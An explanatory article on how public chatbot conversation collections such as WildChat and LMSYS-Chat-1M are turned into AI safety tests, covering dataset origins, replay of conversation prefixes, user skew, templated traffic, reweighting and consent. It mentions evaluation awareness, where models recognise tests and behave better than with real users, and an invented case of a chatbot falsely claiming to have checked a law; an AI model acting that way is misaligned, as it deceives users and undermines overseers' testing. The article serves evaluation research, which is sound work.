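# Public collections of real chatbot conversations as material for AI safety testing

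## What the public conversation collections are and how they become tests

A public conversation collection is a published dataset of recorded exchanges between people and chatbots. Most safety work with such data uses two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each holds about a million conversations, nearly all from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers outside the AI companies search these conversations for cases where a chatbot misled someone or helped with something dangerous, and also use them to estimate how often a newer model would do the same.

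### Why outside testers need recorded conversations

The most direct evidence of how a chatbot behaves is its production traffic, the conversations users have with the released product. The developer can sample that traffic, check the replies and count the bad ones, but almost nobody else can. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that labs usually cannot share these conversations with academics or safety organisations because they are private. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) add in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that companies also guard their users' queries from competitors. Most research groups cannot afford to run their own chatbot to gather new data.

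Testers who don't use real conversations usually use prompts (the text that a user or tester gives a model) written by hand or generated for the test. These prompts cover only the failures their makers thought of. If the makers chose them for difficulty, testers also learn little about how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, too. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it to sort real use from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of those from production traffic. The clues were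 mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Some of those tests were maths and coding exams, which clearly differ from chats, but the tests of honesty and rule-following were just as easy to spot.

Recorded conversations avoid much of this because the people in them were usually not trying to test a model's safety. They are also much duller than a test suite. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, 3% of the conversations consisted of a single message that only greeted the chatbot.

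### WildChat

To build WildChat, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Cornell and two other universities put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts small AI applications. One chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other used GPT-4. In return for free access, visitors agreed to let the researchers record and publish their conversations. They needed no account, and the chatbots lacked the usage limits of a regular ChatGPT account, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the first WildChat release.

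Each request to the chatbot contained the whole exchange up to that point, and Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, had to join 2,713,695 turns into conversations by matching the text, the IP address and the technical details that a browser sends along. (A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply.) They relaxed the address matching where necessary, since some people's IP addresses changed halfway through a chat. This produced 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 of these for a benchmark, WildBench, and published the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses, though that is only a rough guide to the number of people.

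Recording began on 9 April 2023 and stopped in the first minute of 1 May 2024, so Ai2 lists 30 April as the last day. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the replies in about 76% of the conversations. The GPT-4 bot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended it to save money.

The team then kept the service running. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes the resulting collection, WildChat-4.8M, which extends the record to 31 July 2025 and adds later OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o1. The standard release contains 3,199,860 conversations rather than the 4.8 million its name suggests, because it leaves out about 1.54 million that the makers classed as toxic.

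Even that number overstates how much distinct material the larger release contains. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates and everything that also appears in WildChat-1M, which left 2,110,103 conversations, about 1.02 million of them in English. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word strings then removed 768,835 of the English ones, roughly three quarters. Some of these may come from people pasting in a popular prompt. But much of it looks like templated traffic, meaning near-identical prompts that arrive in bulk, usually from scripts, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period. If the larger release isn't filtered first, much of a random sample will probably come from a few scripts.

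*WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) adds replies from more than 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to the existing WildChat dataset. It includes no new users, so it is not a larger recording of real conversations, despite its name.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena releases

Zheng and colleagues gathered the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a free website that ran 25 models. The conversations come from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose. The site had started as a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model. Its side-by-side mode became known as Chatbot Arena, and the team published regular rankings to keep people coming back.

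Vicuna-13B, one size of that model, was the site's default and accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, nearly half. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304 and Anthropic's Claude-2 for 2,241. The collection is therefore a thin record of how commercial chatbots answered people, even in 2023. Zheng and colleagues argued that the users' messages were still valuable, since "one can use other models to regenerate answers if needed". Some of those messages also came from scripts. The team found clusters of prompts that shared a template and chose to keep them. Suh and Chang later filtered out duplicates and templates, which reduced the English part of the collection from 766,545 conversations to 415,087.

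LMSYS-Chat-1M does not include the votes that visitors cast in side-by-side comparisons, which appear in separate releases. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) published 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023. Two years later LMArena (2025), the same project under a newer name, published about 140,000 more. Each record in the later release is a vote, and visitors could keep talking after voting, so several records may come from one session. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds over 24,000 paired exchanges with models that can search the web, a kind of exchange the older collections lack.

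### Shared links and other sources

Other collections depend on people publishing their own chats. ShareGPT gathered ChatGPT conversations through a Chrome extension, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Scrapers copied about 52,000 of them, and later 90,000, before the service closed the interface they used, according to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*. Vicuna's developers trained it to chat using ShareGPT conversations.

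Chatbot companies later built sharing into their own products. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for share-link addresses, then had an automated browser open each page and save the conversation. The collection covers ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, but 102,740 of its 142,808 conversations are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude.

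*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat with links from code repositories, forums and social media, and its maintainers update it every week. They criticize the older collections as out of date, estimating that public datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months. On 9 September 2026, the collection held 104,778 conversations with a 2026 date. When the time of the chat is missing, the date is the day of capture, so some of these conversations will be older.

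OpenAssistant is often listed with these collections, but its contributors wrote the assistant's side of the dialogue as well as the user's. It can therefore supply prompts, but not evidence of how a chatbot behaved. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) notes that collection ended in April 2023.

| Collection | Source of the replies | Dates | Conversations | How collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | Free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces |
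| WildChat-4.8M | The same, plus later OpenAI models | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 in the standard release | The same service, continued |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 25 models, nearly half Vicuna-13B | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena |
| Arena, 2023 release | 20 models | First three months of the Arena | 33,000 | Side-by-side chats with votes |
| Arena, 2025 release | Pairs of anonymous models | 17 April to 25 July 2025 | 135,634 vote records | Side-by-side chats with votes |
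| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Until its interface closed | About 90,000 | Browser extension, then scraping |
| OpenAssistant | Human contributors | Until April 2023 | 66,497 | Crowdsourced writing |
| ShareChat | Five commercial chatbots | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | Share links from a web archive |
| sharetrawl | Nine commercial chatbots | 2022 to September 2026 | 244,484 | Share links from archives, forums and code sites; 31% from ShareChat's list |

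These counts differ between copies. Zhao and colleagues count 46,283 conversations in OpenAssistant, while Zheng and colleagues count 66,497. The copy of WildChat-1M that Suh and Chang downloaded had 837,989 records, about a fifth fewer than the WildChat paper reports, and their copy of ShareChat had 129,584. If a study names a collection but not the release, readers can't be sure what the researchers sampled.

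### From a conversation to a test

Researchers turn these records into tests in four ways, which an invented conversation can help distinguish. Suppose that in June 2023 a tenant opens the WildChat page and asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The chatbot says thirty days. The tenant says six weeks have passed and asks for a firm letter, and the chatbot drafts one that cites a section of the state housing code. The tenant then asks whether the chatbot has checked that this section is still in force. The chatbot replies that it has just looked it up, which is false because it has no means of looking anything up. The conversation has three turns, slightly more than the WildChat average of about two and a half.

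The simplest approach is to grade the replies already recorded in the conversations. A researcher chooses a set of conversations, defines the undesired behaviour that counts as a failure, and has a person or program label each reply. For very large sets, this is often a model judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's replies. The failure rate is the share of replies labelled as failures. The grading procedure has to stay fixed, because stricter instructions to the judge would raise the rate even if the chatbot had not changed.

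The choice of conversations matters as much. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, removed those in which the chatbot refused at once or that WildChat had labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. The tenant's conversation would pass that filter, and a careful reader would mark the third reply as a failure. But that would be a failure of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, and the transcript doesn't show how a 2026 model would have answered.

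A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers put to many models. To build one from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score user prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They kept 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-4 all rated 9 or higher. For a safety test, they took the top five jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions) against each of ten models. They sent these 50 prompts to other models and ran the replies through OpenAI's automatic content filter.

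The tenant's conversation would suit a benchmark on chatbots' false claims to have checked something. The benchmark would have to include the earlier turns, since the final question makes no sense alone. Its builder would also be choosing the conversation because a chatbot had already failed in it. If a new model then fails on 30% of such prompts, that figure is useful for comparing it with another model on the same prompts. It doesn't estimate how often users run into the problem, because the selection leaves out nearly all the conversations in which nothing would go wrong.

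Replaying a random sample of conversations keeps the ordinary ones in the test. The researcher cuts each conversation off after a user message and keeps the part before the cut, called the prefix. A new model reads the prefix and writes the next reply, a step OpenAI calls resampling. A model judge then grades only that reply. OpenAI calls the whole method deployment simulation.

In the notation of Williams and colleagues, X is the new model, Y is the deployment that supplied the prefixes, and *r*<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) is the failure rate for behaviour *c* when X completes a random sample of prefixes from Y. If the judge marks *K* of *N* replies as failures, the estimate is *K*/*N*. The researcher wants *r*<sub>c</sub>(X), the rate in X's own production traffic. The multiplicative error is the larger of these two rates divided by the smaller. If 40 replies in 100,000 falsely claim to have checked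 something, but the rate in real use turns out to be 20 in 100,000, the estimate is off by 2×. When OpenAI ran this comparison with WildChat prefixes, the average error was below 3×.

The tenant's conversation could be cut at any of its three user messages. Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly when they use their own production data, which would give each of the three a chance of being chosen, but with WildChat they replaced only the final reply. Here the new model would be given the question about deposits, the thirty-day answer, the letter with its citation and the tenant's last question, and would have to say whether it had checked. It might admit that it had not. But GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the letter, and the new model might never have produced that citation itself, so replay measures how a new model continues a conversation that an older one began. The data also doesn't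 include the tenant's reaction to the new answer. Williams and colleagues accept this as an approximation, and in preliminary experiments they saw no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns.

Sample size limits how rare a failure replay can detect. If a failure has true rate *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For *N* = 100,000, that chance reaches 95% when *p* is about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, which is the rate Sheahan and Carroll give for their WildChat sample. A much rarer failure will probably not appear, however serious it is.

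**Training a simulated user.** A simulated user is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation. To build one, Suh and Chang first have a model read each recorded conversation and summarize in about a line what the person wanted. They then train a small model to write the person's messages one by one, given that summary and the dialogue so far, and to signal when the person would stop. The tenant's conversation would yield a summary such as "a user who wants a rental deposit back", three messages to imitate and a stopping point.

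After training, the simulated user can start a new conversation with any chatbot and respond to what it actually writes, which is impossible with a fixed prefix. The drawback is that a model now makes up the human's words. Given the same summary, the simulated user might ask for the letter, thank the chatbot and leave without asking whether anyone had checked the law, so the chatbot would have no occasion to give the false reply.

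## Who contributes and how they differ from other chatbot users

These collections contain conversations from people who came across a free chatbot or shared a link to a chat, not from a random sample of chatbot users. If these people ask for different things than users of ChatGPT or Claude do, a failure rate measured on their conversations may be wrong for everyone else, however large the sample.

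The collections contain very little information about their users. WildChat includes a scrambled form of each IP address, the country and state it points to, and some technical details of the browser. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes even less, and neither records age, sex or occupation. Researchers must therefore infer who took part from the website that hosted the chatbot and what people typed.

### WildChat's users

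Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users had some connection to IT, because the chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Links to the chatbot also appeared in several Reddit communities, whose members may be overrepresented.

Based on IP addresses, 21.6% of WildChat's users were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. About 30% of users were therefore in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT while the conversations were being collected. Some of these people may have contributed because they had few other ways to reach the model, a possibility that *AI Fiction in the Wild* also raises. English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

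Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations. Among the opening messages of the English ones, it put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis or explaining decisions, and only 6.7% under coding. These figures don't really support the bias toward coding questions that they thought likely with a technical audience. The "assisting or creative writing" category is very broad, though, since it appears to cover help with ordinary documents as well as stories.

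*AI Fiction in the Wild* counted only fiction, which it defined as conversations where the user had asked for something imaginative, including roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model to classify English conversations from the first release based on their first three exchanges. The model labelled 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction. In a check against 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, 97% of the model's fiction labels were correct, and it identified 94% of the fiction conversations.

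Two percent of the fiction users account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The study estimates there were about 10,000 fiction users, so the 2% would be roughly 200 people. Their stories would make up more than a quarter of all the English conversations. One user returned to the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations, changing a few details each time. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

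It isn't obvious which of these two numbers a tester should use. Commercial chatbots also have heavy users, and a failure rate per reply should count them in proportion to how much they write. But WildChat's heavy users are a couple of hundred people, and the sample depends so much on their habits that its results could be quite different if another couple of hundred had found the page.

Free access without an account probably attracted some contributors. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that these may have included people on low incomes and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited material. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that anonymous users may say things they would avoid on a service that required registration.

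### The visitors to LMSYS's website

Zheng and colleagues describe most of their visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. To see what these visitors asked about, the team took 100,000 English conversations, removed very short and very long prompts, and used an algorithm to group the rest into 20 clusters of similar prompts. GPT-4 then summarized each cluster. Coding and software was the most common topic, with five clusters, and another three consisted of unsafe requests. The team warns that the clusters might not match the real distribution of topics, partly because some seem to come from scripts.

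Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, argue that visitors to the LMSYS site were mainly evaluating models, while WildChat is closer to everyday needs. They found that LMSYS conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and badly defined tasks, and that WildChat prompts scored higher on a rubric for prompt quality. When LMSYS users praised a reply, they had often been trying to get around the model's restrictions.

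Liu and colleagues describe the LMSYS site as a place where visitors rank two anonymous answers. That is accurate for the Chatbot Arena mode, but visitors could also talk to a single model, and the large share of conversations with the default model suggests that many did. The contrast with WildChat may therefore be somewhat weaker than they present it.

Users also differed from model to model within LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's content filter flagged at least one user message. Their counts work out to 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the default model, and 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Perhaps people who wanted explicit stories preferred the larger model, or perhaps a few of them submitted the same prompts repeatedly, since the count includes duplicates. Either way, a sample of conversations with only one model reflects the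 habits of that model's users.

### How much of the material is toxic

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's content filter on several collections and compared the share of user messages it flagged as toxic. The filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples, so with sampling error alone the true share could be roughly 2 to 4%. WildChat's share is still higher, but the evidence isn't precise enough to call it twice as toxic.

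ShareGPT's figure is probably very low because its users chose which conversations to publish, and few people would choose to publish their erotica.

The percentages also depend heavily on the tool. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one tool had flagged, they found that most were toxic, which suggests that each tool misses many toxic turns.

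Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the WildChat user turns that OpenAI's filter flagged, so the toxicity figure is a poor guide to how often people ask for help with weapons or cybercrime. The same prompts also recur. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had used "Narotica", a jailbreak prompt circulated online for generating explicit stories, 3,903 times in total.

This is useful for building a jailbreak test but a problem for estimating a rate for ordinary use, because there is no good public figure to compare it with. *AI Fiction in the Wild* criticizes recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic for not mentioning erotic content at all.

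### A comparison with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) provide the best direct comparison with a mainstream chatbot in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a Microsoft Research study of Bing Copilot's logs. They took conversations from the English-language interface between April and September 2024 and excluded anyone who had appeared in the previous three months, so that nearly all the users would be new. They then sampled about 250 people who had been active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days, which gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. "Low-activity" users were active on 1 to 10 days and "high-activity" users on 26 or more.

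For WildChat they used the 4.8M release, but only conversations from before September 2024, and treated each IP address as a user. They compared the two services on:

- how much people used the chatbot (messages per conversation and conversations per day)
- the length of their sentences, as a rough measure of complexity
- whether the chatbot completed the task
- what the user was trying to do, in nine categories such as looking up a fact or generating text
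- the subject, in 30 categories

GPT-4o-mini assigned the last three. Its labels for task completion are weak. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time, and they often disagreed because a user who just types "Hi" has no task to complete. The subject labels are probably better. In earlier work with a similar prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

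The shares below, in percent, are averages over users, so a person with a thousand conversations counts no more than a person with one.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Business and finance | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
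| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Home and auto | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Entertainment | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days asked for creative writing six times as often as the corresponding Copilot users, and for programming help almost three times as often. They hardly ever asked about travel or home repairs.

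To summarize the gap over all categories, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets, first take their average, *M*, category by category. The divergence is then

½ Σ *P*<sub>i</sub> ln(*P*<sub>i</sub>/*M*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *Q*<sub>i</sub> ln(*Q*<sub>i</sub>/*M*<sub>i</sub>).

This measure is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Hicke and Tomlinson report values of 0.34 for what people were trying to do and 0.28 for subjects when they compare WildChat with low-activity Copilot users, and 0.26 and 0.19 when they compare it with high-activity users. WildChat as a whole therefore looks more like Copilot's high-activity users than its low-activity ones.

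These values appear to be square roots of the formula above, which some standard software returns. Applying the formula to the published subject shares of low-activity users on both services gives about 0.08, whose square root is 0.29. The maximum on that scale is 0.83. The same calculation puts low- and high-activity Copilot users about 0.14 apart. WildChat is therefore further from Copilot's high-activity users than they are from its low-activity users, so WildChat resembles power users only in a relative sense.

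Treating an IP address as a person is the weakest part of the comparison. Someone who chats at home and then at work counts as two casual users, while everyone in a student dormitory may count as one heavy user. Copilot identified people by logins and cookies, which is much more reliable. Errors in identifying people could explain why heavy and casual users look so alike in WildChat, but not the overall gap between the services, which doesn't depend on linking conversations to people.

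Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks by excluding every address with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. The filter dropped about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the release. It may have removed many of the most prolific fiction writers, who averaged nearly 800 conversations each if the estimates in *AI Fiction in the Wild* are right. A tester who samples the unfiltered release could therefore get a more lopsided mix than the table shows.

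Copilot is also an imperfect baseline because it came with a search engine. Early in the study, 62.4% of its conversations were simple lookups and 5.3% were attempts to reach a website, which WildChat users almost never made. Some of the difference between Copilot and WildChat users therefore comes from comparing a search product with a plain chatbot.

Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that casual Copilot users turn into heavy ones as they learn, so WildChat may not show how casual users will behave later. Copilot users who went on to become heavy users already behaved differently early on, and individuals changed little afterwards. Copilot's overall mix did shift, with lookups falling to 49.2% by the end of September 2024, but mainly because new users arrived with different habits. If that pattern continued, a collection that stopped in 2023 or 2024 is missing the habits of people who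 joined later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their users

Both companies publish statistics on how people use their chatbots, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers the free and paid plans that individuals manage, and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore probably understates business and technical use.

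In its 2025 usage study, OpenAI found that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About half of the messages (49%) asked for information or advice. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, compared with 14.5% among low-activity users in WildChat. The gap is wider for fiction writing, which made up 1.4% of messages in OpenAI's study and 34% of English conversations in WildChat. Different definitions are unlikely to explain all of the fiction gap, though WildChat's power users account for a good part of it.

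ChatGPT's users have changed since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports more than a billion users. Guidance, writing and information are still the most common uses, but messages that involve making, analyzing or finding images and other media have grown to 7.8% of the total. People over 35 send a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that users with typically feminine names also account for a growing share, after reaching about half in 2025. WildChat doesn't record age or sex, but its users, who came through Hugging Face and Reddit in 2023, seem unlikely to have had the same mix.

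Claude's users are a closer match in some respects. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in the Claude chat app and Cowork, a separate Claude product, by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, close to WildChat's share of programming and far above ChatGPT's. Computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, compared with 4% of US employment. The share of personal conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

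Anthropic's previous report, which covered February 2026, gave a very different figure for coding, 35% of use, according to the news site The Decoder. The two reports measure different things, since one classifies the task and the other the output. Anthropic (2026) also noted in the earlier report that coding was moving out of the chat app and into its developer interface. Such differences make it risky to compare any two companies' percentages with each other, or with WildChat's, as though they used the same categories.

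How representative WildChat is depends on which product the tester has in mind. By Hicke and Tomlinson's count, it overstates coding roughly threefold compared with ChatGPT use, but hardly at all compared with use of the Claude app.

### Templated traffic

Computer programs sent some of the prompts in WildChat. Its chatbot was free and had no usage limits, so developers could send prompts in bulk without paying OpenAI. These automated prompts usually consist of fixed instructions followed by a new piece of text each time, such as a job advertisement to summarize.

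Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, used in 200,698 conversations, was an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Others were instructions to generate training data, write Russian descriptions of films, or translate recipes into French.

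Nine of the ten largest templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded later conversations from their analysis. The tenth, a long prompt for writing image descriptions for the image generator Midjourney, may have come largely from people who pasted in a popular text, so a template doesn't prove that a script was used. Filtering out every templated conversation shrank the spikes after September 2024 by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and users remained abnormally high. The filter probably misses many scripts because it requires an exact match.

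Templates can distort a failure rate much more than ordinary differences in topic can. The Zexy prompt makes up 6.27% of the release. If a new model playing Zexy told the other players that it was human in half of its replies, that prompt alone would add 3.1 percentage points to the model's overall rate of false claims to be human. The sample would effectively contain one observation of this behavior, even though it would look like thousands.

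In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for prompts that make models behave unexpectedly. As a simple way to clean the data, they grouped prompts with the same first 100 characters, ignoring spacing, and kept at most five from each group. This rule reduces the 200,698 Zexy conversations to five.

The rule takes little compute and needs no model, but it misses templates in which the variable text comes first. It also removes some real people's conversations. The first 100 characters of the time-travel romance stayed the same from one version to the next, so the rule would probably remove most of that user's 30-odd conversations. Because the rule thins some groups and leaves others alone, the remaining prompts are no longer a random sample of conversations. That was fine for Karvonen and colleagues, who wanted variety, but someone who wants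 to estimate a rate has to decide first whether bulk requests belong in the traffic being measured. They mostly don't for a consumer chat app, but they may make up most of the traffic on a developer interface.

### How skew changes a failure rate, and what reweighting can fix

An invented example shows what a difference in topics does to an estimate. Suppose a new model fails in 2% of creative-writing chats and in 0.2% of all others. Take Hicke and Tomlinson's figures for low-activity users as shares of chats. Creative writing is then 21.6% of chats in WildChat, and the overall failure rate is

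0.216 × 2% + 0.784 × 0.2% = 0.59%.

Among low-activity Copilot users creative writing is 3.5% of chats, which gives

0.035 × 2% + 0.965 × 0.2% = 0.26%.

Although the model is the same and behaves the same way within each topic, the WildChat estimate is 2.2× too high for Copilot. That error is comparable in size to the average error OpenAI measured in practice, which was under 3×.

Reweighting corrects this. The tester labels each conversation by topic and gives it a weight equal to the topic's share in the target traffic divided by its share in the sample. For creative writing that is 3.5/21.6, or about 0.16. For everything else it is 96.5/78.4, or about 1.23. With 100,000 conversations, the sums come out like this:

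| Topic | Conversations | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21,600 | 432 | 0.16 | 70 |
| Everything else | 78,400 | 157 | 1.23 | 193 |
| Total | 100,000 | 589 | | 263 |

The weighted total of 263 in 100,000 gives 0.26%, the right answer for Copilot.

To reweight a sample, the tester needs the target's topic shares, measured with the same classifier that labelled the sample. A change of definition can move a share by more than the skew the tester is trying to remove. For example, three counts put the share of writing in WildChat at 61.9%, 34% and 21.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson published their classification prompts along with Copilot's subject shares, so testers outside the company can reweight a sample to match Copilot's 2024 users. For ChatGPT or Claude, they would have to translate between the company's categories and their own.

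Probably the most doubtful step in reweighting is the assumption that chats on the same topic fail equally often in both places. Creative writing in WildChat includes a lot of erotica and jailbreaks, and a Copilot user who wants a birthday poem may run into quite different failures. Errors in the larger category's failure rate matter more. If Copilot's other chats really failed at 0.4%, perhaps because they include more health questions and quick lookups, the true rate would be 0.46%, but reweighting would still give 0.26%. Using finer topics helps a little, but checking the assumption requires grading a sample of the target's own conversations.

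Weighting also can't make up for conversations that the sample lacks. Travel accounts for 0.6% of chats among low-activity WildChat users and 3.2% among Copilot users, so each WildChat travel chat has to count as more than five to match Copilot's share. A sample of 100,000 chats would contain about 600 about travel, too few to detect a failure that occurs once in several thousand travel chats. Requests that involve pictures are now a noticeable part of ChatGPT's traffic, but a collection of typed text has almost none to weight up. WildChat doesn't record age or occupation, so testers can't adjust for them even where a company publishes the figures.

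## Consent, licences and personal information

WildChat's makers didn't ask visitors for personal details, but many visitors typed them into their messages anyway, along with questions about their health, business emails and other people's names. Anyone who builds a test from these conversations needs to know what the visitors agreed to, what the licences allow, and what the makers removed before publication. A test can't measure how a model responds to requests that were removed.

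### What visitors to WildChat and LMSYS agreed to

Visitors to WildChat's chatbots had to give permission twice before they could start chatting. They first accepted an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, according to *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes the pop-up that followed: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

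The pop-up is unusually clear about publication, but it gives no purpose. A visitor in 2023 might have expected researchers to read the conversation, but few would have guessed that OpenAI would later replay it on a new model, or that a stranger might choose their message for a set of jailbreak prompts. In practice, permission to publish covers these uses, because nobody can control what readers do with open data. But people who clicked OK had no chance to object to safety tests, because the pop-up didn't mention them.

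LMSYS required visitors to accept its website's terms of use before chatting, and Zheng and colleagues treat that as consent to release the conversations. They don't describe asking users separately about publication. People often accept terms of use without reading them, so this is weaker evidence that users knew their chats would become public than if they had clicked to accept a sentence saying so.

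LMSYS (2024) announced that it would remove personal information from some conversations, share them with the company whose model had answered, and release them to the public later. This early access affects tests as well as privacy, because a company could train on prompts that later appear in a benchmark.

LMArena, the site's successor, later asked users to agree to much more. Under its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025), users granted the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to their content for all legal purposes and acknowledged that they had no expectation of privacy. They also promised not to enter medical, financial or other sensitive personal information, or anything sexual or offensive. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) has since replaced these terms, which date from September 2025. Neither version shows what the contributors to LMSYS-Chat-1M accepted in 2023.

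The fullest notice comes from a smaller project, a browser extension presented in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) that lets people donate their chats with open models. The notice warns that what people write in a conversation may identify them. It also says that they can ask for removal at any time, but that someone will very likely have saved an old copy by then. Both warnings turned out to matter, but WildChat's pop-up contains neither.

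### Conversations from shared links

Nobody asked the people whose conversations are in ShareGPT, ShareChat or sharetrawl whether they could be used for research. They created a public page for a conversation, and someone else later copied it. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe ShareGPT as conversations that users had opted to share, but also criticize it for collecting data without consent. Both descriptions are fair, because users chose to make their conversations public but didn't agree to have them collected in a dataset.

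It's also unclear how well people understood what sharing a link meant. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of chatbot users, the researchers planned to ask participants who they thought could see a shared ChatGPT link and whether they knew how to delete one. In their questions, they referred to collections like ShareGPT as "leaked conversations".

Yan and colleagues, who built ShareChat with an ethics board's approval, argue that shared links have a scientific advantage because people decide to share a conversation after it is over. WildChat's users knew that researchers were recording them and may have behaved better than usual.

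ShareChat's own figures don't support very well the idea that being watched made WildChat's users more careful. OpenAI's content filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, and more careful users should probably have had the lower rate. As with ShareGPT, ShareChat's low figure probably reflects what people choose to share, so collections of shared links avoid the bias from being watched but add a selection bias.

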